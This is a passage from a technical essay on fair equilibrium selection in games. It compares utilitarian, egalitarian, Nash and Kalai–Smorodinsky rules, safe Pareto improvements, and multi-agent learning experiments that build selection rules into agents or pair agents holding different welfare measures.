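The lottery described earlier sends both players to Bach with probability p and otherwise to Stravinsky, with average payoffs of 2 + 2p and 2 − p. Every other equilibrium is worse for both players than some lottery of this kind, so the argument is about which value of p is fair.

| Rule | Calculation | p | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Maximise 4 + p | 1 | 4, 1 |
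| Egalitarian | Maximise 2 − p | 0 | 2, 2 |
| Nash | Maximise (2 + 2p)(2 − p) | 1/2 | 3, 1.5 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Set (2 + 2p)/4 equal to (2 − p)/2 | 1/2 | 3, 1.5 |

The last rule, which Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975, gives each player the same fraction of their maximum possible gain over the fallback. Here the fallback is zero and the maximum gains are 4 and 2, so each player receives three-quarters of their maximum. *Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs* (2026) compares the same four rules for two self-interested agents who must settle on a correlated equilibrium, and notes that their strategies may depend on the rule.

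Alpha fairness is a formula that includes three of these rules, depending on its parameter α. It is utilitarian at α = 0, matches Nash welfare at α = 1, and approaches the egalitarian rule as α grows. In this game, it makes player 1's payoff 2^(1/α) times player 2's, or as close to that as the lottery allows. Any α up to 1/2 therefore gives Bach every time, and α = 2 gives p of about 0.24.

### Harsanyi and Rawls

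Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, defends the utilitarian rule with an argument he first made in the 1950s. If a person had to choose the concert before learning which player they would be, with an equal chance of being either, they would expect half the total payoff: 2.5 at Bach, 2.25 with a fair coin and 2 at Stravinsky. Harsanyi adds that the equal chances can express the moral principle that everyone's interests start with the same weight, rather than a guess about probabilities.

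The argument is strongest when people actually change places. If the two players swap roles every evening, each gets 5 over two evenings at Bach and 4 over two at Stravinsky, so Bach, the utilitarian choice, is better for both. If the roles are fixed, the gain from choosing Bach goes to player 1.

John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), also asks what people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", but he expects them to judge each arrangement by its worst position. Decision theorists call this the maximin principle. The worst position has a payoff of 1 at Bach and 2 at Stravinsky, so maximin selects Stravinsky.

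Harsanyi thinks nobody could live by maximin. Someone in New York with a dull local job offer and an excellent one in Chicago would have to take the dull one, because the flight to Chicago might crash, however unlikely that was. In his moral example, a doctor has enough antibiotic for one of two pneumonia patients. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Rawls's maximin principle favours the cancer patient, who is worse off, while Harsanyi would treat the otherwise healthy patient, who would gain more.

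Small changes to the payoffs produce equally awkward cases for both rules. If Stravinsky gave each player 1.01 instead of 2, the egalitarian rule would still select it over Bach, and player 1 would lose 2.99 so that player 2 could gain 0.01. If instead Bach gave player 2 only 0.01, the utilitarian rule would still select Bach, with a total of 4.01 against 4, and player 2 would get 1.99 less than under Stravinsky.

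Rawls would object that player 1's pleasure does nothing for player 2. *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* recounts that he accused utilitarians of ignoring the distinction between persons by applying to a whole society the principle one person uses to make choices. He also appealed to Kant's principle that people must not treat one another merely as means. Harsanyi replies that denying someone a resource they had no prior right to is not using them. If it were, he says, it would be worse to sacrifice one patient's great need to another's small one. Rawls answered in 1974 that he meant maximin for a society's basic institutions, not for small decisions such as how a doctor treats patients. That would exempt the choice of one evening's concert from maximin, but perhaps not a rule that a market operator applies to millions of people.

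Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls built his version of the veil of ignorance to model reciprocity between separate people, while Harsanyi built his to model an impersonal concern for everyone. On this view, neither made a technical mistake about decisions under uncertainty, so more work on decision theory won't settle whether p should be 0 or 1.

*Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2023) turns the veil of ignorance into a game in which one party designs a world and an adversary then decides who in it the designer will be. The designer follows maximin if the adversary can choose freely, because the adversary will pick the worst position, and is a utilitarian if the adversary must give every position the same chance. The cases in between can be measured by w, the highest probability with which the adversary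 can make the designer player 2. The designer's expected payoff is then 2 + p(2 − 3w), so Bach is better when w is below 2/3 and Stravinsky is better when it is above. Choosing Stravinsky therefore requires a belief that the worse position is more than twice as likely as the better one, which is short of complete pessimism.

### The case for a bargain

In 1950, John Nash listed four conditions for a reasonable settlement. No available alternative should be better for both sides, identical positions should be treated identically, and the settlement should not depend on the units or the zero point of anyone's payoffs. The last condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, is that removing options nobody chose should not change the settlement. Only the rule that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over a fallback meets all four.

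The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule violates the last condition. Suppose the players can get Bach tickets for at most half of their evenings, so p cannot exceed 1/2. Nash's rule still selects 1/2, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule moves to 2/7 because player 1's best possible average has fallen from 4 to 3.

*Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) explains that the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule satisfies individual monotonicity, which requires that a player not lose when the options improve for them. Nash's rule can violate it. Suppose two players can choose any lottery over (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.75), and each has a fallback payoff of zero. Both rules pick (0.75, 0.75). If the players gain a new option, (1, 0.7), player 2 can get at least as much as before for any payoff player 1 might receive. Yet Nash's rule moves to the new option, which reduces player 2's payoff from 0.75 to 0.7. The Kalai–Smorodinsky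 rule raises both players' payoffs to about 0.77.

Nash's rule is more convincing as a forecast of bargaining than as an account of fairness. Garrido-Merchán explains that when two players take turns making offers, the split approaches Nash's as they become more patient. But bargaining can reward qualities that have little to do with fairness, such as a greater tolerance for risk. In one of his examples, two players divide one unit of a resource. The first values a share x at x, and the second, who dislikes risk, values the remaining share at √(1 − x). Nash's rule gives the first player two-thirds, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives that player 0.618, still more than half.

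The fallback can matter even more. In Bach or Stravinsky, replacing a fallback of zero with the uncoordinated averages leaves p at 1/2 under both rules. But suppose that if talks fail, player 2 can get 1 alone, while player 1 still gets nothing. Nash's rule now selects Stravinsky every time, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives p = 1/3, with payoffs of 2.67 and 1.67. This fits the finding in *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026) that Nash's rule tends to respond more strongly to one side's bargaining advantage. The paper also mentions some experimental evidence that people prefer something closer to Kalai–Smorodinsky. Both rules take the fallback as given, so an actor who can worsen another player's alternatives can get a better settlement under either.

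### Comparing one player's payoffs with another's

Any rule that adds or ranks different people's payoffs assumes that those payoffs are measured on the same scale. The next table shows what each rule does when player 2's payoffs, including the fallback payoff, change in ways that do not affect the equilibria.

| Rule | p originally | p if player 2's payoffs triple | p if all player 2's payoffs rise by 1.5 |
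|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Egalitarian | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Nash | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Hall and colleagues classify such rules by how much they require comparing players' payoffs. The utilitarian rule needs a common unit, so that one more point means the same for everyone, though players' zero points may differ. The egalitarian rule needs both a common unit and a common zero, because it has to identify who is worst off. Nash welfare needs neither. In their two-car example, tripling the first car's costs changes the utilitarian and egalitarian choices but not the Nash choice, and the egalitarian rule gives that car the most charge.

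The Nash choice ignores the scale of each person's payoffs, which protects it from inflated reports but also hides real differences in need. In Harsanyi's antibiotic example, if the fallback is no treatment, a coin toss decides which patient gets the drug under Nash's rule, whether the healthier one stands to gain five years or fifty. Hall and colleagues want the designer to choose the rule openly, to suit the information that people can measure and trust, rather than always use the rule that compares people's payoffs least.

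One compromise is to rescale each player's payoffs so that their worst outcome is 0 and their best is 1. Player 1's payoffs become 1 at Bach and 0.5 at Stravinsky, and player 2's become 0.5 and 1. The total is 1.5 at either concert and under every lottery between them, so the utilitarian rule now ranks them all equally. The egalitarian rule now selects the fair coin, which gives each player 0.75.

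This remedy depends on outcomes that never happen. Suppose player 1 gains a third action, wrecking the evening, which pays player 1 nothing and player 2 −6 whatever player 2 does. Player 1 would never use it, because tossing a coin between the concerts is always better, so the equilibria stay the same. But player 2's scale now runs from −6 to 2. On that scale Bach is worth 0.875 to player 2 and Stravinsky is worth 1, so the totals are 1.875 and 1.5 and the utilitarian rule picks Bach. The difference between the two concerts for player 2 has shrunk from half the scale to an eighth of it, even though nobody lied about their payoffs. Scaling only over the efficient equilibria would prevent this, although someone who could add or remove an equilibrium could still change the scale.

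### Fair procedures

People may also accept an outcome because of how it came about. Myerson argues in *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria* that justice can make an equilibrium focal. If both players know that people regard equal payoffs as just, each may expect the other to choose Stravinsky. Even a selfish player will then choose it too.

Binmore (2006), in *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, goes further and suggests that fairness norms evolved to select among equilibria. Our ancestors' repeated interactions formed a game with countless efficient equilibria, and groups needed a way to settle on one. Binmore offers this history to replace the philosophical foundations that Rawls and Harsanyi gave their theories. It may explain why people care about fairness, but it can't show that a particular norm is fair. A custom of always going to Bach would also solve the coordination problem,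 and player 2's descendants might come to see it as natural even though it favours player 1.

Authority can work in the same way. Mailath, Morris and Postlewaite (2016), in *Laws and Authority*, observe that a law works by changing how people expect others, including the police, to behave, since it does not by itself change what anyone gains from breaking it. A ruler's power to select equilibria rests on similar expectations, and a reputation for fairness can create them. Herodotus tells of Deioces, who judged his neighbours' disputes so fairly that people came from other villages to consult him. When he stopped, disorder returned, and the Medes made him king. His fairness as a judge helped him gain power, but it did not oblige him to rule fairly.

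A coin toss needs much less trust. Istrate (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, describes a version without a mediator, in which each player tosses a coin. They might choose the Bach concert if the coins match and the Stravinsky concert if they differ. If one coin is fair, the result is fair whatever the other player does, as long as both players reveal their coins at the same time.

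In the symmetric game, with payoffs of (3, 2) and (2, 3), choosing the equilibrium by a fair coin flip seems clearly fairer than always choosing Bach, yet a strict utilitarian has no reason to prefer it. Peter Diamond raised this objection to Harsanyi in 1967. The usual argument for the coin flip is that someone who had a fair chance and lost has less to complain about than someone who never had one.

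How fair a coin toss is depends partly on how long its result lasts. A new toss every evening will bring player 2's average payoff in the asymmetric game close to 1.5. A single toss that settled the next ten years would have the same expected payoff, but could leave player 2 with 1 every evening. A fair draw also can't correct an unfair list of options. A mediator who wants to favour player 1 could toss a fair coin between "always Bach" and "Bach three times in four". Even when the coin gives both equilibria an equal chance, player 1's expected payoff in the asymmetric game is twice player 2's. Whether that is unfair depends again on whether their payoffs are comparable.

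### A floor under each player's payoff

A planner who cannot settle these arguments can still limit the harm by guaranteeing every player a minimum, which works without anyone having to establish the chooser's motives. If each player must average at least 1.5, then 2 − p ≥ 1.5, so p can be at most 1/2. A utilitarian and an actor who cares only about player 1 will both choose exactly 1/2, for a total of 4.5 instead of 5. An actor who favours player 2 will choose Stravinsky, which leaves player 1 with 2, still above the minimum.

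The floor then largely determines the outcome. A floor of 1 allows every lottery, and no lottery can meet a floor above 2. Between those levels, each 0.1 added to player 2's expected payoff lowers player 1's by 0.2. Someone who can't choose the equilibrium directly may therefore try to influence the floor.

Setting a floor of 1.5 for everyone also requires assuming that the players' payoffs are comparable, whereas guaranteeing each player three-quarters of their best payoff does not. Under that guarantee, player 1 must get at least 3 and player 2 at least 1.5, which only the fair coin achieves. No higher fraction is possible, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule amounts to setting the highest proportional floor that the game allows.

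### Safe Pareto improvements

Another safeguard keeps the default and changes only the outcomes that are bad for everyone. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, imagine two countries whose delegates might go to war over a desert. The countries cannot predict what the delegates will do, but they can tell the delegates to raise no armies and to bargain exactly as they would have done otherwise, treating a clash of demands as if it meant war. If the delegates comply, the results are the same, except that a harmless stand-off replaces the war. A safe Pareto improvement is an arrangement like this one, which leaves no player worse off however the original game would have gone.

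The concertgoers can do something similar. Each delegate names a concert, choosing as if both players would get nothing if the names differed. If the names do differ, a fair coin decides which concert both players attend. If the delegates randomise, this raises the players' average payoffs from 1.33 and 0.67 to 3 and 1.5. If the delegates would have agreed on Bach anyway, the players still meet there.

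The arrangement is safe only if the delegates actually ignore the coin. If they took it into account, player 2's delegate would always name Stravinsky, because a coin toss is worth 1.5 to player 2 and an evening at Bach is worth only 1. Player 1's delegate would always name Bach, so the coin would decide every evening. If the default had been Bach, player 1 would then lose 1 on average.

Even when it works, a safe Pareto improvement doesn't fix an unfair default. If the players would have ended up at Bach anyway, the method can't help player 2, because Bach is already Pareto-optimal. The method can also serve someone other than the players. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) studies an outsider who decides which game two people will play without predicting how they will play it. Its general definition of a "safe improvement" lets the outsider rank outcomes by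 criteria other than Pareto improvement, but only the Pareto version protects the players.

There are also many safe improvements to choose from, because the delegates' employers could use any lottery between the concerts after a mismatch, not just a fair coin. If the delegates would have randomised, sending every mismatch to Bach gives averages of 3.56 and 1.22, and sending every mismatch to Stravinsky gives 2.44 and 1.78. The players still disagree about Bach and Stravinsky, but less is at stake because both do better than the default in either case. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that a player can often benefit by accepting whichever safe improvement the other demands.

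*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) offers a partial solution for players who act through computer programs that can read each other's code. Each program announces which improvements on a failed outcome it would accept, and the programs pick from the overlap. If players are confident that nobody will punish them for being flexible, each has reason to accept terms that guarantee both players at least their lowest payoff in any efficient outcome. In Bach or Stravinsky, those payoffs are 2 for player 1 and 1 for player 2. This guarantee protects both players if they fail to coordinate, but it doesn't protect player 2 against the choice of Bach, where player 2 already gets 1. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that their method cannot guarantee more in general.

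Payments make safe improvements possible in more games, but the gains may all go to one side. In the scheme that Sauerberg and Oesterheld study, the players commit to turning each result of a symbolic version of the game into real actions and payments, then play the symbolic version. The new payoffs must preserve everyone's original incentives, so each player's payoffs can only be scaled up or down and shifted by a constant. Suppose the concert payoffs are in money. Bach has the highest total, so its payoffs of 4 and 1 cannot change. Player 2's other payoffs are 0 and 2, and any rescaling that keeps the 1 fixed and raises one of them must lower the other, so player 2 gains nothing. Player 1 can gain up to 1 when the symbolic result is Stravinsky and up to 2 when the players mismatch. If both randomise, player 1's average doubles to 2.67 and player 2's stays at 0.67.

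Selling the surplus to an outsider can spread the gains. The players always go to Bach, pay each other whatever the symbolic result requires, and give the remainder to an investor who bought the right to it in advance. That right is worth 3 units to an investor who expects the players to randomise. Sauerberg and Oesterheld split the price equally, which here would bring the players' average payoffs to 2.83 and 2.17. However, some other splits are also safe, so the players could argue about how to divide the price as well.

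Sauerberg and Oesterheld also generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Allowing payments made safe improvements more common and more valuable, but it tended to make choosing between them harder, because the players can then dispute how to split the gains. *Three Barriers to Kantian Cooperation under Inequality* (2026) describes unequal agents who must agree unanimously to cooperate and then bargain over how to share the benefits, knowing that they will return to the original Nash equilibrium if the bargaining fails. To avoid a dispute over the split, they may settle for a cruder form of cooperation that leaves nothing to bargain over, even when a more flexible one could be fairer.

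## Computer experiments in which one selection rule serves all agents

In most computer experiments with learning agents, the researchers decide what is fair themselves, by choosing one selection rule and building it into every agent. Such experiments are good evidence of how well a rule works when everyone follows it, but much weaker evidence of what happens when the actor making the choice has a stake in the outcome, because the researchers have no such stake.

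### Four rules for one learning method

In 2003 Amy Greenwald and Keith Hall introduced Correlated-Q learning, a method for games that move through a series of states, such as positions on a grid. Each agent estimates the value of every joint action in a state to every player, counting later payoffs as well as immediate ones. The estimates for one state form an ordinary payoff table. The agents compute a correlated equilibrium of that table, play it, and revise their estimates using the payoffs they receive.

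Most tables have many correlated equilibria, so the agents also need a selection rule. Greenwald and Hall's four rules respectively maximise the sum of the payoffs, the smallest payoff, the largest payoff, and the payoff of one named player. These rules would choose as follows in the two games used so far.

| What the rule maximises | Bach or Stravinsky | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| The sum | 4, 1 | 5.25, 5.25 |
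| The smallest payoff | 2, 2 | 5.25, 5.25 |
| The largest payoff | 4, 1 | 7, 2 or 2, 7 |
| Player 1's payoff | 4, 1 | 7, 2 |

Maximising the largest payoff ensures that one driver wins in chicken, but it doesn't determine which one. Maximising a named player's payoff does, and naming driver 1 gives the same result as if driver 1 owned the mediator. But all the agents have to name the same player. If each agent in Bach or Stravinsky named itself, they would go to different concerts and get nothing.

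Greenwald and Hall tested the method on small grid games, where two players walk towards goals and can get in each other's way. In practice, the agents settled on equilibrium policies. Agents can do this under a rule that favours one player as well as under one that maximises the sum of the players' rewards.

### A network that solves games

In 2021 Luke Marris and others used correlated equilibria to train populations of agents. Their method keeps a collection of policies for each player. In each round, it estimates a table of payoffs for every combination of policies, selects an equilibrium of that table, trains a new policy for each player as a best reply to it, and adds that policy to the player's collection. The equilibrium selected in one round therefore affects which policies exist in the next.

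The researchers wanted a rule that always selects a single equilibrium. They proposed the one whose probabilities have the smallest sum of squares, which spreads play as evenly over the joint actions as the obedience constraints allow. In Bach or Stravinsky, this rule sends the players to different concerts 7 times in 17. Player 1 averages 1.76 and player 2 averages 0.88, for a total of 2.65, compared with 4.5 if a fair coin flip decides which concert they both attend. Marris and colleagues acknowledge in their 2022 paper that rules that ignore payoffs, like this one, lead to equilibria with low payoffs.

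Their 2022 network combines the two aims. Write μ(a) again for the probability of recommending joint action a. The network looks for the equilibrium that maximises

λ × Σₐ μ(a) × W(a) − Σₐ μ(a) × ln[μ(a) / τ(a)].

The welfare term W scores each joint action, and λ is its weight. The second sum, the relative entropy, measures how far the plan departs from a target distribution τ. A further term controls how much players may gain by disobeying. The user supplies W, λ and τ.

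Suppose the target is a fair coin flip between the two concerts. Every lottery between them is an equilibrium, so the obedience constraints have no effect and the solution weights each concert by e^(λW). The table gives the resulting probability of Bach.

| Welfare term W | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the payoffs | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Player 1's payoff | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
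| Player 2's payoff | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

A user who maximises player 1's payoff with a weight of 1 gets the same plan as a utilitarian with a weight of 2, because moving from Stravinsky to Bach raises player 1's payoff by 2 and the sum of payoffs by 1.

The network also rescales each player's payoffs to a common average and spread before solving the game. As with the earlier 0-to-1 scale, a utilitarian who computed the welfare term from the rescaled payoffs would rank the two concerts equally.

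Marris and colleagues trained the network on randomly generated games and penalised bad solutions directly, without solving the games in advance. The network assigns a weight to each incentive to deviate, and a formula turns those weights into the probabilities of the joint actions. A conventional solver takes about 0.05 seconds per game with eight actions per player. The network solves 4,096 such games in 0.0025 seconds, about 80,000 times as fast per game.

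The researchers measured error as the share of probability that the network puts on the wrong joint actions. For networks trained and tested on games of the same size, the error was 1.2% with four actions per player, 0.5% with eight and 0.3% with sixteen. The conventional solver failed on every game with 32 or 64 actions per player, so they had no exact answers to compare with the network's at those sizes.

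The most relevant result for selection comes from a network trained only on games with eight actions and tested on games with sixteen. Its plans were coarse correlated equilibria with no measurable violation, but they were not the equilibria its user asked for. About 11% of the probability was on the wrong joint actions, compared with 20% if every joint action had been given the same probability. A player who checked only whether they could gain by deviating could not detect such an error, or a deliberate substitution.

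### What symmetry protects

Swapping two players in the network's input also swaps them in its output. In the symmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky, where the simplex method would choose the same concert every time, the network must therefore give both concerts the same probability unless the user's welfare term or target favours one. This prevents accidental favouritism between players in identical positions. It doesn't help player 2 in the asymmetric game or stop a user from asking for a biased result.

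The network treats the order of the actions as arbitrary too. Duan, Ma and Deng (2023), in *Are Equivariant Equilibrium Approximators Beneficial?*, prove that solvers with this property need fewer training games to reach a given accuracy, but that the property can destroy welfare when the solver looks for Nash equilibria. In one of their examples, each player chooses A, B or C:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
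| A | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0.51 |
| B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0.51 |
| C | 0.51, 0 | 0.51, 0 | 0.01, 0.01 |

Nothing in the payoffs distinguishes A from B, so the solver must give them equal probability. If both players toss a coin between A and B, each averages 0.5, and either would do better by switching to C. The only Nash equilibrium the solver can choose is therefore the one where both play C, which has a total payoff of 0.02 instead of 2. If 0.01 and 0.51 are replaced with ε and 1/2 + ε, the loss approaches 100% as ε shrinks to zero.

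A mediator avoids the problem by tossing one coin for both players and sending both to A or both to B. This treats the labels alike and keeps the total at 2. Duan and colleagues prove that solvers for correlated and coarse correlated equilibria can always satisfy this kind of symmetry without losing any welfare. The loss comes from requiring symmetry without giving the players a shared signal.

### Swapping the rule in games with many states

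In *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zardini and colleagues (2024) extend older selection rules to stochastic games, where the players' actions affect the next state as well as their payoffs. Their program has a critic, which estimates what each joint action is worth to each player from a given state onwards, and an actor, which treats those estimates as a one-shot game and applies a learning rule designed for such games. Zhang and colleagues prove that as the players' random mistakes become rarer, the program comes to select equilibria in stochastic games by the same criterion as the learning rule does in one-shot games.

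They demonstrate this with a two-stage stag hunt, in which the players get 3.75 each if both choose Stag at both stages and 1 each if both choose Hare. They try two learning rules. In log-linear learning, one randomly chosen player at a time reconsiders and usually picks the best reply, and mistakes are rarer the more payoff they lose. In the rule by Marden, Young and Pao described earlier, players settle when they are content. Each rule was run 100 times, with 10,000 updates per run. Play concentrated on Hare, the safer choice, under log-linear learning and on Stag under the second rule. The game, the critic and the starting policies were the same, so the difference between earning 1 and 3.75 came from the learning rule alone.

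Both equilibria in this game divide the total equally, so the experiment can't show what the rule would do to a player whose interests conflict with maximising the total. The theorem does cover such games, and it assumes that every agent runs the prescribed rule. Shah and Marden found that the second rule gives extra weight to a player who is harder to please. The framework applies that rule afresh in every state, so a player could presumably exploit it in the framework too.

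Each agent must observe the others' actions and keep an estimate for every joint action, which takes more memory and computation as the number of agents grows. The guarantees hold only in the long run, and there is no bound on how long that takes.

Except for the Correlated-Q learning rule that names a player, these experiments all aim at outcomes that the researchers consider good for the group. But someone who wanted to favour particular agents would have to change only the optimisation objective in Correlated-Q learning, one input to the network, or one interchangeable component of the stochastic-game framework. The steering experiment in which a mediator maximised player 1's poker winnings shows that such a change can work.

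### Whether limits on regret prevent lopsided outcomes

*Phi-Actor-Critic* combines a utilitarian objective with what it presents as a safeguard for individuals. During training, the method estimates each agent's regret, which is how much the agent could have gained by switching actions. If an agent's average regret exceeds 0.15, the penalty on that regret rises until the policies adjust. The paper argues that the agent who gives way in a lopsided equilibrium has high regret, so the penalty discourages such equilibria.

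The payoffs in its own version of chicken contradict this argument:

| Outcome | Payoffs | Regret of each driver |
|---|---|---|
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| Driver 1 goes straight, driver 2 swerves | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Both go straight | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the lopsided outcome, driver 2 has no regret, because they get 1 and would get 0 by going straight. In a single round, the limit therefore allows (4, 1) and forbids (3, 3). It also allows (7, 2) in the earlier version of chicken, for the same reason. Every pure Nash equilibrium passes such a test, however unequal it is, because by definition no player in it has regret.

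The limit is stricter than the obedience constraints for correlated equilibrium because the method counts regret in each round without subtracting the losses from rounds in which switching would have hurt. If the drivers never crash, they can both swerve in at most 15% of rounds. At that maximum, they could split the remaining wins equally and average 2.575 each, or driver 1 could win all the remaining rounds, for averages of 3.85 and 1.30. Both arrangements satisfy the limit and give a total of 5.15.

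Yet in the experiments the method reached balanced play in chicken, and mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma where each player could gain 2 by defecting once. The agents played 25 rounds at a time and could react to each other's past actions, so an agent that expected retaliation would have less regret about cooperating. That could explain the results, as could the utilitarian objective, which favours both outcomes. The one-shot payoffs rule out the explanation given in the paper.

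Larger tests compared the method with standard ways of training several agents at once, usually over five runs. In a task where agents must spread out to cover landmarks without colliding, it had the best average reward, −42.2 against −53.6 for the runner-up. In a game of tag, the difference between agents' accumulated regrets was 54 with the new method, compared with more than 2,100 for the two alternatives. But one of those alternatives, MAPPO, had a reward of 228 in that game, while the new method had 13. The paper interprets the smaller difference in regret as fairness, but two agents can have equal regret and very unequal payoffs, as the drivers at (4, 1) do.

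A further experiment removed the regret limit from the tag agents. Average reward fell from 12.6 to 10.9, with a standard deviation of about 7 in both cases, and total regret rose from 482 to 510. The paper doesn't report how the difference between agents changed, so the experiment can't show that the limit caused the smaller difference.

The best evidence on unequal payoffs comes from Harvest, a game in which agents pick apples that grow back only if enough other apples remain nearby. The Gini coefficient measures inequality and is 0 when everyone gets the same. The last column is the total multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient.

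| Method | Total reward | Gini coefficient | Combined index |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Phi-Actor-Critic* | 134.3 | 0.26 | 99.4 |
| MAPPO | 116.6 | 0.18 | 95.5 |
| QMIX | 94.5 | 0.40 | 59.3 |

The new utilitarian method collected 15% more than MAPPO but, despite the regret limit, divided it less equally. It leads by 3.9 on the combined index, which is about half the standard deviation of MAPPO's results. MAPPO would rank first if the index gave inequality slightly more weight.

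### What fair rules cost

A more direct way to get equal payoffs is to select for them. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2022), in *Correlated Equilibria and Fairness in Concurrent Stochastic Games*, added a "social fairness" rule to PRISM-games, a program for checking the behaviour of systems with several agents. The rule picks the equilibrium with the smallest difference between the highest and lowest payoffs.

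In the opening example, three cars meet at a junction, and car 2's path crosses those of the other two. A car that gets through safely receives 5, and a car that yields loses 5. If all three yield, each loses 10, and cars that crash lose far more.

| Selection | Car 1 | Car 2 | Car 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total, with or without a mediator | 5 | −5 | 5 | 5 |
| Most equal correlated equilibrium | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
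| Most equal Nash equilibrium | −9.25 | −9.93 | −9.32 | −28.5 |

With a mediator, the most equal equilibrium uses a fair coin to decide whether car 2 goes or the other two do. The group's total payoff is then 5 units lower than under the utilitarian rule, since car 2 gains 5 and the others lose 5 each. Without a mediator, the cars in the most equal equilibrium yield to one another almost all the time. Even car 2, the loser under the utilitarian rule, does worse in this equilibrium than it does under that rule. The egalitarian rule defined earlier would never choose this equilibrium, because it maximises the lowest payoff rather than minimising the difference between payoffs.

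A reckless player can change which equilibrium is selected. Suppose car 2's payoffs change so that it loses only 4.5 if all three cars proceed and crash. It would now rather crash than yield to the other two, so the original outcome is no longer a Nash equilibrium. The Nash equilibrium with the highest total then sends car 2 through first, with payoffs of −5, 5 and −5. Kwiatkowska and colleagues report that the best correlated equilibrium doesn't change, but it must change slightly, because car 2 would gain 0.5 by disobeying the original instruction to yield. A mediator can stay very close to the original outcome by occasionally telling car 3 to yield as well, so that car 2 risks a crash with a much larger loss if it disobeys. The total is then about 4.94, and car 2 gains almost nothing by being reckless.

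Equality reduced total welfare much less in their larger case studies. In one, users of a shared radio channel each want to send a packet as soon as possible, but two who transmit at the same time are likely to fail. The utilitarian rule puts the users in a fixed order, so the last one waits longest. The fairness rule uses a shared random signal to decide who sends next, which gives everyone the same expected time and changes the total by less than 2%. In a game about investing in a public good, the fairness rule also equalised the players' expected capital and reduced the total only slightly.

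The radio users are interchangeable, which explains most of the difference from the junction. Randomising the fixed order once at the start would equalise their expected times without changing the total. The small remaining loss probably arises because the rule selects for equality again in every later state, for instance by favouring users who have had fewer chances to send.

For two investors in a simulated stock market, finding the equilibrium with the highest total payoff took 48 seconds and finding the most equal one took 40 minutes, although part of the gap comes from using different solvers.

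*Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs* tests the four bargaining rules described earlier on two travellers who can save time by passing certain points together. The tests used standard grid maps, with 100 random scenarios for each setting of some factors and thousands for others. In scenarios with more than one equilibrium, the average individual travel times were nearly identical under all four rules. The utilitarian rule gave the shortest total time and the egalitarian rule the longest.

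The paper concludes that agents can adopt a shared social objective without giving up much individually. This is partly because, in its equilibria, the travellers cooperate along a single continuous stretch and stop at the same point, so much of what one gains the other gains too. The averages may also hide conflicts in individual games. If a rule favours the first traveller on one map and the second on another, the gains and losses can cancel out across thousands of random maps, but a traveller who makes the same journey every day would be favoured or disadvantaged every time.

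## Computer experiments in which each agent brings its own measure of welfare

Unlike the agents in the experiments above, agents that meet in a market will usually have different owners, who train them separately and may disagree about what a good outcome is. Nobody then chooses the equilibrium for the whole group. Two agents that each pursue a reasonable measure of welfare can end up with an outcome that is bad by both measures.

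### When two fair rules meet

Stastny and colleagues tested this in 2021 with four games. Two of them, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, have one obvious cooperative outcome. In the Coin Game, a red and a blue player walk around a grid collecting red and blue coins. Each player gains 1 for taking a coin of either colour but loses 2 whenever the other takes a coin of their colour, so both do best if each collects only their own.

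The other two games are bargaining problems. One is the asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky, played repeatedly. The other is an asymmetric Coin Game in which two coins appear at a time. Both players must step on one coin together to take it, and only the player of the matching colour can take the other. Always taking the shared coin gives the highest total payoff, but one player gains more from it. Under a rule that also takes equality into account, the other player sometimes takes a private coin instead.

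One of the two training methods was a form of tit-for-tat. Each agent learned one policy that maximised a chosen welfare function and another that hurt the other player as much as possible, and it switched to the second when it judged that the other player had defected. The welfare function was either the sum of the payoffs or the sum minus a penalty for inequality. The researchers paired each agent first with its training partner and then with agents from separate training runs. They scored each pair by the share of the possible gain it achieved, using whichever welfare function gave the higher score, so a low score means the pair did badly on both.

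In the prisoner's dilemma and the original Coin Game, agents from separate runs usually still cooperated. In the two bargaining problems, scores fell slightly when such agents had the same welfare function and sharply when they had different ones.

In Bach or Stravinsky, an agent that maximises the sum of payoffs goes to Bach, and one that wants equal payoffs goes to Stravinsky. If they play each other, both get nothing, so they do worse than two players who randomise. This can happen even if both agents are generous. If player 1's agent wants equality and player 2's agent maximises the sum, each goes to the other player's favourite concert.

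In the asymmetric Coin Game, the result depended on which player held which view.

| First agent's rule | Second agent: sum | Second agent: equality | Second agent: accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Equality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accepts either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

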